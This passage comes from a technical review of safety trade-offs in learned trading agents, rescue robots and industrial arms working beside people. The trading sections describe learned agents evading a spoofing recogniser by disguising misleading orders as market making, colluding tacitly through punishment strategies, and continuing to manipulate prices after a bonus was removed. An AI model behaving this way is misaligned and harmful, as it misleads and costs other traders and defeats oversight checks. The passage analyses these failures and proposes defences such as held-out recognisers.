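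The recogniser also has to remain accurate while the agent is optimising against it, but it was tested on a spoofer that wasn't trying to avoid detection. A learning agent tries many variations and earns a high reward for any that are profitable and get a low Θ. Byrd describes earlier work in which a learned spoofer disguised its orders as market making, the legitimate practice of continually offering to buy and sell. A fairer test would grade the agent with a second recogniser not used in its training and measure other traders' losses.

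A false alarm reduces the reward for an honest trade, so the agent may abandon a lawful strategy. For example, an honest trade that earns $500 and gets a Θ of 0.4 brings a reward of only $300. The low false-alarm rate may not apply to market makers, who constantly cancel and replace their offers, because Byrd's simulated traders didn't include any. If the recogniser misses misleading behaviour, the harm remains and training reinforces the behaviour. Making the recogniser more sensitive reduces misses but usually increases false alarms.

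Finally, the simulated market has to react realistically. Spoofing was profitable in Byrd's simulation because the order-book traders responded to misleading orders. If real traders are harder to fool, the agent might learn a different strategy.

Other simulations also show that the rules of the market matter. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), doubling an order's size less than doubles its lasting effect on the price, so a trader can profit purely from its own effect on prices. A learning agent that wasn't given the market's rules found profitable manipulation when volatility was moderate, but no method found any when it was high. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) links manipulation to a particular price rule, as its title suggests. Its agent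 kept manipulating prices after the researchers removed a bonus for doing so, and its average gain rose from 43% to 51%. A simulator with the wrong price rule could therefore hide a problem that would appear in a real market.

Tsaknaki and colleagues call for careful reward design and regulatory safeguards, but recent work that tests these measures is hard to find. The reward in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) penalises holding the asset during a crash, which limits the owner's exposure, but it doesn't penalise misleading other traders.

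### Traders that learn to collude

Harm can also come from how learned traders respond to one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates Q-learning traders that know an asset's true value and trade with others who don't. Each Q-learning trader is rewarded only for its own profit and cannot communicate. It observes the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price.

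Suppose there are two such traders, a share is worth g more than the market expects, and each share bought raises the price by m. If the traders compete, each buys g/3m shares and earns g²/9m. If they act as a cartel, each buys only g/4m shares, which raises the price less, and earns g²/8m, 12.5% more. In a market with little random trading, the learned traders captured about three quarters of that extra profit, earning about 10% more than they would have by competing.

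They reached this outcome through something like a threat. Each trader placed restrained orders as long as the last price had moved moderately. After a large move, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which reduced both their profits and so made it unprofitable to abandon restraint. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the traders, the extra profit disappeared.

This mechanism works only when traders can infer each other's actions from prices, which requires little random trading and many investors who ignore short-term news. Under other conditions, the traders still earned more than competing traders would, but because of a learning error. Suppose an aggressive order earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 8, but the aggressive order's results vary widely. After some bad luck, a trader might estimate the aggressive order's value at 5, switch to the cautious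 one and rarely try the aggressive one again, so it never corrects the mistake. If good luck raises the estimate to 15, the trader keeps placing aggressive orders and soon learns their true value. Both traders therefore end up too cautious, which happens to raise their joint profits.

Both mechanisms make markets less liquid and prices less informative. In the market with little random trading, the two traders took about 108 units of profit per round from other investors. If they had competed, they would have taken about 98, so collusion accounts for roughly 10 units.

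A recogniser that checks one trader's orders would probably miss a cartel. In the two-trader example, a cartel member differs from a competitor only in placing orders that are 25% smaller, and Byrd's recogniser doesn't use order size. Even a recogniser that did would detect only that the trader's orders were modest.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion is defined by how agents would react to one another rather than by the outcome. Dou and colleagues tested for such reactions by forcing one trader to trade aggressively for a single round. When there was little random trading, both traders traded aggressively in the next round. When there was a lot of random trading, the other trader didn't react, so there was no punishment to detect.

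### How likely collusion is in real markets

The traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second of US trading hours, that would take between 3 and 8,500 years. In a workshop discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) questions whether anyone trains for so long, and notes that market conditions change and data may be too scarce. Dou and colleagues point out that firms often train trading programs in simulators, where long training is feasible. But their traders learned by playing against each other, whereas a firm training alone would have to simulate its rivals, and its program might not cooperate with the real ones.

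Collusion is also easier when the algorithms are similar. In the experiments described in an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues gave all the traders the same algorithm and settings, which they say helps collusion but is not necessary for it. In a simulation of product pricing, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two agents built on language models began sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds, but pairing one of them with a Q-learning agent prevented it. The type of algorithm also matters, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that two other learning algorithms settled on competitive prices where Q-learning colluded. Real firms may use less varied algorithms than these experiments suggest, since *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that traders with similar training data or the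 same underlying model may share errors.

Separate research on market makers supports the learning-error explanation. In HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), simulated market-making programs sometimes quoted almost twice the competitive price, even after about a million trades. They stopped experimenting too early because random results made it hard to tell whether a lower price would be profitable. Adding more of these programs moved prices closer to the competitive level.

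Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory may prevent collusion based on punishing rivals but encourage the kind that comes from learning errors, by making those errors worse.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. Other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called, but whether there was an agreement matters a great deal in law.

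### What US and EU law prohibits

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the act, has said that reckless trading is not enough for a spoofing violation. Byrd infers from this that accidental spoofing by a learned agent may currently be lawful. Lack of intent would presumably be a weaker defence for an owner who knew the agent was spoofing and kept using it.

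The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, even if nobody intended to mislead. It explicitly covers algorithmic trading. A separate directive requires member states to make market manipulation a crime, at least when it is serious and intentional. An agent that learned to spoof without anyone intending it could therefore break the regulation even if nobody had committed that crime.

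Collusion without an agreement is harder to address under existing law. The main US ban on cartels applies to financial markets, but Dou and colleagues say that enforcers look for communication or shared intent, which leaves collusion between learned trading agents largely unaddressed. EU competition law likewise targets agreements and "concerted practices". The earlier version of the paper reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has warned about such collusion, and that Gary Gensler, then its chair, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input.

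Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require firms to train their agents with several recognisers of harmful behaviour. A regulator would then need to test the agents with recognisers that the firms hadn't used, since an agent can score well on the ones it trained with and still mislead other traders.

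## Rescue robots, where delay also does harm

Stopping is usually a safe fallback in driving and trading, although the robotaxis stranded by San Francisco's power cut showed its limits. A rescue robot has no such fallback, because a victim may die while the robot waits outside a burning building. An objective that penalises only collisions and damage assigns no penalty to that outcome. Measuring harm against a default action of sending no robot doesn't help, because a victim who dies waiting for a slow robot would have died without it too.

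### Two routes to one victim

In a hypothetical example, a robot can take either of two routes to an injured person. The short route takes 20 minutes, and the robot gets trapped or breaks down on 10% of attempts. The long route takes 40 minutes, and the robot fails on 2% of attempts. If p is the chance of losing the robot, t is the travel time in minutes and the victim's chance of survival falls by a factor of $e^{-k}$ each minute, the robot saves the victim with probability

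$$(1-p)\,e^{-kt}$$

| Decline in survival per minute (k) | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.43% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 3% | 0.49 | 0.30 |

At 1% a minute, the short route is clearly better, even though it loses five times as many robots. The two routes tie when

$$k = \frac{\ln(0.98/0.90)}{20} \approx 0.0043$$

or about 0.43% a minute. When the risks are small, this is roughly the extra chance of losing the robot (8 percentage points) divided by the extra minutes (20).

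So far, losing the robot matters only because the victim dies. An operator might also subtract a harm weight λ, measured in lives, for each robot lost. At k = 1%, the long route is better only if λ is above about 1, which means valuing the robot as highly as a person. Few would value the machine itself that much, but other people may depend on it. Suppose a second victim is trapped but stable, and the robot is certain to save them if it survives the first trip. Both routes then save 1.64 people on average. If two stable victims are waiting in addition to the first, the long route is better. But if there is one second victim, also declining at 1% a minute and needing a similar trip, the short route saves that person 54% of the time and the long route 43%, so the short route is still better.

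Reinforcement learning can represent this decline with a discount factor. Multiplying the reward for a rescue by 0.99 every minute has almost the same effect as a 1% decline in survival. CVaR is less useful here. With α = 0.2, it gives the two routes the same score, because every mission in the worst fifth ends in a death on both routes.

### STEP and the cost of uncertain ground

*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner for robots that explore caves, rubble and other rough ground. Engineers wrote its hazard formulas, and it finds paths by search and optimisation rather than by learning from trial and error. The team, based mainly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, developed it further for the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

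STEP divides the ground into a grid and uses laser scans to estimate several hazards in each cell, including obstacles, steps, slopes and slippery surfaces. Each hazard has an average cost and a variance. A gap in the scan, for example, might be a hole or just a spot the laser missed, and this uncertainty grows with distance. STEP treats the hazards as independent and normally distributed, so their weighted sum is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The cost of the cell is its CVaR:

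$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point with a share α of the curve's area to its left. (Fan and colleagues define α the opposite way, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here.) The fraction multiplying σ is 0.2 at α = 0.9, 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1.

Suppose a robot can cross either clearly visible rubble, with μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.05, or a patch of shadowed floor, with μ = 0.20 and σ = 0.20. At α = 0.9, the floor has a risk score of 0.24 and the rubble 0.31, so the robot crosses the floor. At α = 0.1, the floor's score is 0.55 and the rubble's is 0.39, so it crosses the rubble. Lowering α makes the robot more cautious, mainly by making it avoid ground it can't see well.

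STEP chooses a path by adding up the costs of its cells and a small penalty for distance. This assumes the worst share of outcomes in every cell at once, as the stepwise trader that never bet did at every step. If a path crosses 100 cells with independent errors and σ = 0.1 in each, the standard deviation of the total is 1, so the margin for the whole path should equal the multiplier, but STEP adds 10 times that. Real errors are partly shared between neighbouring cells, which narrows the gap, but STEP is still more cautious than its α suggests.

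A second planner then works out movements the robot can make over a short distance, with lower speeds on riskier ground. (The published formula raises the speed limit as risk rises, but the accompanying text makes clear that the opposite is intended.) If every option leads to a collision, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

Fan and colleagues compared caution settings on 50 random simulated maps, with a goal 8 m away. The robot usually took shorter paths at α = 0.95, but at α = 0.05 it made long detours over safer ground. They plotted path length and the highest risk along each path, but did not measure travel time or count failures. The results therefore show the direction of the trade-off, but not the minutes and lost robots needed for the two-route calculation.

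STEP also ran on real robots. A wheeled robot explored two levels of an abandoned subway, where maps drawn at more cautious settings closed narrow openings and enlarged obstacles. The penalty for crossing a doubtful area fell as the robot got closer and saw it better, so a route rejected at first could become usable later. In a lava tube in California, a four-legged robot reached every goal it was given and covered 420 m in 24 minutes, an average of about 0.3 m/s. Neither field test compared runs at different caution settings, so it is unclear how much time caution added.

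If the robot is trapped and finds no acceptable path, STEP avoids freezing by gradually raising α until one appears. The robot then takes a risk it would have avoided earlier, which makes sense when staying put would end the mission.

In a longer paper, also called *STEP*, Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) extended the planner to account for the type of terrain as well as its shape. They also added recovery manoeuvres for a robot that is already touching a wall or tilted on rubble, and let a legged robot choose its gait according to the risk. They tested the system in a cave, in a mine and at the site of the competition final.

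### How much room to leave

More recent work tests how caution affects the number of victims found. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) does this only in simulation, with robots searching a grid of rooms and corridors while a fire spreads. On dangerous ground, a robot may slip one cell in a random direction after it moves.

One study compared three rule-based planners that look four steps ahead. The first has no safety margin and checks only the cells on its planned path. The second has a fixed margin, so it also checks that every cell the robot could slip into is safe. The third has an adaptive margin, which applies only where the robot estimates some chance of slipping. That estimate falls as repeated scans reduce uncertainty about the ground. Each planner controlled one robot for up to 300 steps on the same 500 maps, each with 12 victims.

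| Planner | Found every victim | Found every victim without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Fixed margin | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Adaptive margin | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The fixed margin ruled out many narrow passages. In one run with the adaptive margin, the robot stopped next to a victim, scanned until it was confident enough, and then went through the gap. On maps that both planners completed, the robot took 14 more steps with the adaptive margin than with no margin, and 13 fewer than with the fixed margin.

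Whether the adaptive margin is better than none depends on how much a collision matters. If a complete search with a collision is worth a fraction f of one without, the planner with no margin scores 50.2 + 47.0f and the adaptive one scores 81.2 + 0.4f. They tie at f = 0.67. The adaptive margin is much better if collisions usually wreck the robot, because f is then near zero, but the planner with no margin finds more people if collisions cause only cosmetic damage.

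The adaptive margin also relies on accurate sensing. Dimša and colleagues added errors to the robot's readings of terrain danger, which range from 0 to 1. The robot never hit a wall or a victim with errors of up to 0.2, but it did in 3.6% of runs with errors of up to 0.4.

### A learned searcher and its safety check

Dimša and colleagues also trained a search policy with reinforcement learning. An early version of the reward penalised the robot for exposure to fire and dangerous ground, and the robot learned to do very little. They removed those penalties and rewarded the share of the map explored. The final reward gives 10 points for each victim found and 50 for finding them all, plus up to 50 for the area explored. It deducts 1 point for hitting a victim, 0.1 for hitting a wall and 0.005 for each step.

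These weights penalize both hitting victims and delay lightly. Hitting a victim loses a tenth of what finding one earns, and 500 steps of delay lose 2.5 points, a quarter of the reward for finding one victim. The discount factor of 0.999 encourages speed more, because it makes a victim found after 500 steps worth 61% as much as one found immediately. The victims in these search tests stay still and can't die, so the tests leave out the main harm that delay causes.

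A run-time filter rejects any move the policy proposes if the destination appears blocked, burning, too dangerous or occupied by a victim, or if the robot might slip into a similar hazard. The fixed-margin planner then chooses a replacement, and if it finds no safe move, the robot waits. In another version, the planner takes over permanently once the robot has gone 40 steps without seeing anything new.

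The table gives averages over 250 test maps, with six victims on each and a limit of 500 steps. Harm events include collisions and random mishaps on dangerous ground.

| Controller | Found every victim | Share of victims found | Collisions | Harm events | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, no margin | 94% | 95% | 0.2 | 6.5 | 274 ms |
| Planner, fixed margin | 36% | 63% | 0 | 11.9 | 129 ms |
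| Learned policy | 43% | 77% | 117.7 | 175.8 | 12 ms |
| Learned policy with filter | 30% | 71% | 0 | 12.0 | 40 ms |
| Learned policy with filter and takeover | 40% | 72% | 0 | 12.1 | 53 ms |

Without the filter, the learned policy collided about once every four steps. The simulator blocks the move and records the collision, so the robot loses a step but is not damaged. A real robot that collided this often would probably break down before it found any victims. If all the collisions were with walls, the penalties would total about 12 points per mission, while finding all six victims earns at least 110.

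The filter eliminated collisions and cut harm events by 93%, but the share of missions that found every victim fell from 43% to 30%. Letting the planner take over raised that share to 40%, at which point the planner was issuing about 65% of the commands.

The planner with no margin found far more victims than any other controller and had the fewest harm events. A search ends once the robot has found everyone, so finishing early probably reduced its exposure to danger. The learned policy's main advantage is that it decides faster, but even the slowest planner took only about a quarter of a second per decision.

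The test also favoured the planner with no margin in two ways. The corridors were wide and safe, so a margin had little to protect against, and that planner used a less pessimistic fire forecast. Each flammable cell next to a burning one had a 3% chance of catching fire at each step. The planner with no margin assumed 30%, while the fixed-margin planner, which also served as the filter's backup, assumed 100%. The cautious controllers may therefore have failed to finish some searches because of a bad forecast rather than the safety margin. Dimša and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these effects.

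### Finding people and getting them out

In PA-SaR, explorer robots map the building and look for victims, while rescue robots lead victims to an exit. A central supervisor program can combine the robots' maps and assign tasks by auction. A rescue task starts with 10,000 points and an exploration task with 100, so rescues take priority.

The supervisor made searching more effective. Four robots looked for 20 stationary victims on 216 maps, and a search succeeded if they found everyone the fire had not killed. They succeeded on 91.7% of maps with the supervisor, 75.9% when they only shared their maps and 50.5% when they worked independently. Successful searches took an average of 178 steps with the supervisor and 221 when the robots worked independently. The supervisor also reduced collisions between robots from 16 per mission to about one.

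In the study, the supervisor receives every robot's scans at every step, which is unlikely to be possible deep inside a damaged building. The figures above suggest that if a team lost contact from the start, its success rate might fall from about 92% to 50%. The study doesn't test losing contact midway, which could leave robots following outdated assignments.

In a second comparison, on 100 maps with 10 victims each, a team of three explorers and one rescue robot covered ground faster with the supervisor but rescued fewer victims, averaging 2.21 with it and 2.83 without it. Dimša and colleagues take this as evidence that search and evacuation are separate problems. But the test limited the benefit of faster searching, because only the rescue robot's own sightings created rescue tasks. When an explorer found a victim, no robot was sent to help. The result shows a weakness in how this team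 passed on information, and it may not apply to a team whose explorers can call for a rescuer.

In a third study, every robot could rescue victims, and victims moved on their own. The victims varied in age and in how readily they trusted a robot, and they followed one only if their trust was high enough. According to a curve fitted to the results, about 1.9 of the 10 victims reached an exit within 300 steps when there were no robots. The first pair of robots added about 0.76 rescues, the second 0.51, the third 0.26 and the fourth almost none.

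How the robots led people also mattered. One version always headed for the exit. The adaptive version first approached the victim until the victim could see it, then led the way, stopping whenever the victim fell more than four cells behind. The table shows the average outcome for 10 victims and four robots.

| Guidance | Rescued | Died | Still inside after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lead | 2.34 | 2.13 | 5.53 |
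| Adaptive | 3.08 | 2.05 | 4.87 |

The robots that slowed down for victims rescued 32% more people, so in this case slowing down saved time overall. Deaths barely changed, because nearly all the additional people rescued would otherwise have still been inside when the simulation ended, and some of them might have got out later.

None of these team studies used the learned search policy, so there is evidence on how many people it finds when working alone, but none on how many it would help to save. The simulated victims can all walk, whereas real ones may be unconscious or pinned under rubble and unable to follow a robot. People can also trust a robot too much. Dimša and colleagues cite evacuation experiments in which people followed a robot even after seeing it behave unreliably.

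### When to stop and check position

Caution can also mean stopping to gather information. An underwater robot drifts off course and may have to surface to find out where it is. Surfacing too often wastes time, but the robot can run into rocks if it goes too long without checking. In *When to Localize?*, Shek, Torshizi and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to decide when a robot should stop and check its position. Their example is a search for a crashed aircraft's flight recorders.

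The policy chooses between moving and checking, and loses 1 point for each check. A harm budget limits the chance of failure to 40%, where failure means hitting an obstacle or not reaching the goal. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training. To estimate its risk, the robot keeps 100 guesses of its position and counts how many have hit an obstacle. It also receives its estimated distance to the goal.

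Shek and colleagues trained the policy on one small simulated map and tested it on two larger ones, with 100 runs on each. The robot had a 20% chance of drifting sideways at each move. On the first test map, it reached the goal in 57% of runs, compared with 31% for the best alternative, and averaged 19.7 checks. On the second, it reached the goal in 61% of runs, compared with 29%, and averaged 22.4 checks. Its failure rates of 43% and 39% were close to the 40% limit, given the small number of runs.

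The alternatives included a standard learner that lost 256 points for a failure and 1 for each check. Despite this seemingly severe penalty, it checked its position only 4.8 and 2.6 times on average on the test maps. One reason may be its discount factor of 0.95, which makes a failure 50 actions away count as only about 20 points. It may also have learned habits that suited only the training map. Shek and colleagues tried one penalty setting, so a larger penalty or less discounting might have closed some of the gap.

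They count checks but don't report mission times. A delay of a few hours may not matter much for flight recorders. But if a person were waiting and their chances fell by 1% a minute, the 19.7 checks on the first map would be worthwhile only if each took less than about 3 minutes. This assumes that the best alternative never stopped and was otherwise equally fast. The alternatives did stop sometimes, so the true threshold would be somewhat higher.

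A 40% limit is also very loose for a rescue. In the two-route example, a robot that failed 40% of the time would save the victim in at most 60% of missions even if it arrived instantly, compared with 66% for the slow route.

### More goals with the same number of violations

One experiment suggests that caution can sometimes make a robot faster. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of safety tests for learned controllers. The robot had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible while avoiding 10 obstacles and 10 restricted areas that it could physically cross. The researchers compared a learner that ignored violations in training with one that penalised their average cost and one that penalised their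 CVaR.

| Training | Goals reached in 100 episodes | Steps per goal | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 239 | 418 | 0.05 |
| Average violation cost | 329 | 304 | 0.06 |
| CVaR of violation cost | 448 | 223 | 0.05 |

The steps per goal are the 100,000 steps available divided by the number of goals. The CVaR learner reached 36% more goals than the one trained on the average and 87% more than the one with no risk term. (The published success rate of 100% for the CVaR learner is a scaled figure and doesn't mean that it reached every possible goal.)

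Enwerem and colleagues also conclude that their method reduces collisions, but the violation costs are almost identical, and their table doesn't separate collisions from trips through restricted areas. An obstacle blocks the robot without destroying it, so an episode continues after a crash. Collisions therefore waste time, so avoiding them may help a robot reach more goals.

It is also doubtful that focusing on the worst outcomes caused the improvement. Halving α from 0.1 to 0.05, which makes the learner more cautious, changed neither the number of goals reached nor the average violation cost. Enwerem and colleagues still prefer the stricter setting for safety-critical tasks because its risk penalty in training was low, although its predictions were slightly less accurate. As published, the risk term depends only on violations recorded earlier, not on the network's predictions, so it is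 hard to see how it would steer the network towards safer actions. The five random seeds varied the test episodes, and Enwerem and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so some of the difference between 329 and 448 goals may be due to luck in training.

### What a robot is worth

In all of these systems, the researchers decided how much delay to accept for the robot's safety before anyone knew the details of a mission. That tradeoff depends on α and the distance penalty in STEP, on the reward weights and the filter in PA-SaR, and on the 40% limit in the work of Shek and colleagues. None of these settings includes the price of a replacement robot or the number of people who still need the one in use.

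The rescue service pays for a lost robot, but the victim suffers from a delay, so a service with a tight budget has a reason to choose cautious settings. Its records will then show few lost robots, even if people died waiting. Recording how long each victim waited would make the harm from delay visible.

An incident commander is better placed than a software designer to set the rate, because the commander may know that one victim is bleeding heavily or that no spare robot is available. STEP's caution level can differ between robots and change during a mission, so in principle a commander could adjust it. But a caution level of α = 0.1 means little to a commander choosing between two tunnels, who needs to know how long each route will take and how likely the robot is to get through. Engineers would first have to record how often robots fail on ground with a given terrain cost, because STEP's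 terrain cost is not a probability of failure.

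## Industrial robot arms working beside people

A factory arm can usually stop without endangering anyone, but a victim may die if a rescue robot stops. Stopping a factory arm lengthens its cycle time, the time it takes to finish one part. Much of this delay comes from two methods of protecting workers, which apply whether the arm learned its movements or an engineer programmed them.

### Keeping a distance or limiting the force

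Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough from the worker that it can stop before they touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits its force.

The detailed rules for both come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes it as filling a gap in ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, whose 2011 edition didn't address robots that work alongside people. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into a new edition of Part 2 of ISO 10218, which covers complete robot installations. The rules for calculating the separation distance are now in a binding annex, while the contact limits are in an annex that only gives guidance. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety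 depends on the whole application, including what the arm is carrying.

Under force limiting, the arm's top speed depends on its mass and shape and on tabulated limits for force and pressure, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains. A simple model treats the worker's body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact. The top speed is then

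$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_p}{m_r + m_p}$$

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, $m_r$ is the moving mass of the arm and $m_p$ is the mass of the body part. Suppose F is 200 N, k is 25,000 N/m and $m_p$ is 40 kg. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the standard.) An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg could then travel at 0.45 m/s, and one with a moving mass of 40 kg at only 0.28 m/s.

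The standard has separate limits for a brief knock and for sustained contact, such as when an arm traps a hand against a table. A sharp tool can exceed a pressure limit with very little force, so an arm that carries one usually has to stay away from people.

### Calculating the distance

The separation distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment a sensor detects the worker and the moment the arm is still:

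$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b + e$$

Here $v_h$ is the worker's speed towards the arm, $v_r$ is the arm's speed towards the worker, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ is the stopping time and b is the distance the arm covers while braking. The last term, e, allows for measurement error and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before it is detected. If nothing measures the worker's speed, the default is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

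For an illustrative arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s over 0.15 m, with 0.2 m for reach and error, the distance is

$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 \text{ m}$$

At half the speed, steady braking takes half the time and a quarter of the distance, so the arm needs only about 0.69 m.

| Arm speed | Worker's movement | Arm's movement | Reach and error | Distance required |
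|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.20 m | 0.51 m |
| Almost still | 0.16 m | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.36 m |

At every speed above about 0.08 m/s, the worker's own movement is the largest term. Slowing the arm helps mainly because a slower arm stops sooner, which leaves the worker less time to walk into it. Halving the reaction time through quicker sensing would also save 0.13 m at full speed.

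Stopping times vary a good deal between arms. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reports a stopping time of 0.43 s on one arm and a reaction time of 0.1 s, and a worker could walk 0.85 m in the combined time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a common factory arm, before allowing for reach and for errors in locating the worker. That calculation assumes the arm can stop from 5 m/s in 0.1 s while travelling 5 cm. Braking at a constant rate over that time would take 25 cm, raising the separation distance to about 0.44 m.

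### The cost in cycle time

In a typical cell, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, the arm runs at full speed when the worker is far away, slows down when the worker comes closer and stops when the worker is very close. Suppose the illustrative arm needs 10 seconds of movement per part at full speed, and a worker spends 4 seconds of each cycle between 0.69 m and 1.09 m away. If the arm stops whenever it can't run at full speed, each part takes 14 seconds. If it slows to half speed instead, it does 2 seconds' worth of work in those 4 seconds, and each part takes 12. An arm that always ran at half speed would take 20. (These figures leave out the time spent braking and speeding up.)

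A cell can also combine the two methods. If the arm stays within the contact limits at 0.45 m/s, it can keep moving at that speed however close the worker comes. The distance rule allows it to go faster once the worker is more than about 0.65 m away.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports productivity measurements from two working factory cells. In each, a laser scanner stops the arm when someone enters a fixed zone around it. A large zone lets the arm move fast, but people only walking past keep triggering stops. A small zone avoids many of these stops, but the arm must move more slowly.

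The best size therefore depends on how many people walk past. Slowing the example arm from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s shrinks its zone by about 9 cm and adds 1.1 seconds to a 10-second cycle. If each stop adds 5 seconds, the smaller zone saves time only if it prevents more than one stop every 4.5 cycles.

Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts. Their software replayed those movements against each possible zone, counted the stops, and recommended the zone that lost the least total time to stops and slow movement. In one cell, it recommended reducing the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. For the illustrative arm, that change would lower the top speed by 18%, so output would rise only if fewer stops saved more time than the slower movement lost.

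Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The result comes from real production, which is rare in this field, but non-disclosure agreements kept most of the data private. The published results don't include the number of stops, the length of the test or separate figures for each cell, so it is hard to judge how much of the 9% came from the new zones. Bajrami and colleagues cite another method, which adjusts the zone continuously. It cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone, but in a simplified setting where the worker's position was already known.

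The camera only gives advice, which a safety engineer reviews. The laser scanner still stops the arm, so a camera error can make the advice worse but can't disable the protection. Even so, only two companies agreed to take part, and both were reluctant to change a safety set-up that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In an earlier survey of German firms that install robots, 75% said that safety standards limit performance, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. Some arms may therefore run more slowly than the rules require because nobody wants to pay to prove that a faster setting is safe.

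### How a run-time filter works

A fixed zone treats all of an arm's movements alike. A run-time filter checks each movement separately, so the arm can work closer to people when it is moving slowly or in another direction. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a filter for a simulated learned arm mounted on a worktable. It applies separation monitoring as follows:

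1. Five times a second, the learned policy proposes a new position for the arm's joints.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, the filter plans the next small step towards that position, followed by a braking movement that ends in a complete stop.
3. The filter calculates all the space the arm could occupy before it stops, and all the space the person could reach in the same time.
4. If the two never overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, it carries out the braking movement that the filter approved one step earlier.

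The arm starts at rest and takes a step only if it can still stop safely afterwards. It therefore always has an approved way to stop, however badly the policy behaves.

In the illustrative example, the gap between the arm and an approaching worker closes by up to 2.6 m/s, or about 1 cm between checks. If the gap is 1.11 m, it could shrink to about 1.10 m by the next check, which is still enough room to stop, so the arm continues. If the gap is 1.095 m, waiting until the next check might leave too little room, so the arm brakes.

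Thumm and Althoff compared learners with and without the filter, using recorded movements of a real person. In the first test, the arm had to reach random positions. About 20% of runs without the filter ended in a dangerous collision, compared with none of the filtered runs. The success rate was about 65% for both. In about 10% of the filtered runs, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped, which the researchers count as a safe collision. The other 25% of filtered runs ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

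In the second test, the person stood in the arm's most direct path. Without the filter, the arm hit the person in almost every run during the first half of training and in about 25% of runs later, and it never learned to get round them. With the filter, it learned to do so and had no dangerous collisions. A collision ended the run, so the filter also gave the learner more practice at finishing the task. The study doesn't report how long successful movements took, so the filter's effect on cycle time is unknown.

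### What filters and penalties guarantee

Thumm and Althoff also tried giving the unfiltered learner a large penalty for collisions. They say it didn't help, but they don't publish the figures. A penalty doesn't rule out a collision on a particular movement, and neither does a harm budget, which limits only average harm. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) make the same criticism of budgets in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, because an average spreads danger over a whole run but a collision takes only a moment.

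A filter's guarantee covers every movement, including those made early in training, but it holds only if the filter's assumptions are correct. This filter assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s, that the sensors locate every joint to within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. If a worker's hand moved at 3 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, it would cover an extra 0.56 m in the 0.4 seconds the illustrative arm takes to react and stop, which is more than half of the separation distance.

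The filter also assumes that a stationary arm is safe. This is reasonable when a person can step back, but much less so when the arm has stopped with a hand trapped underneath it.

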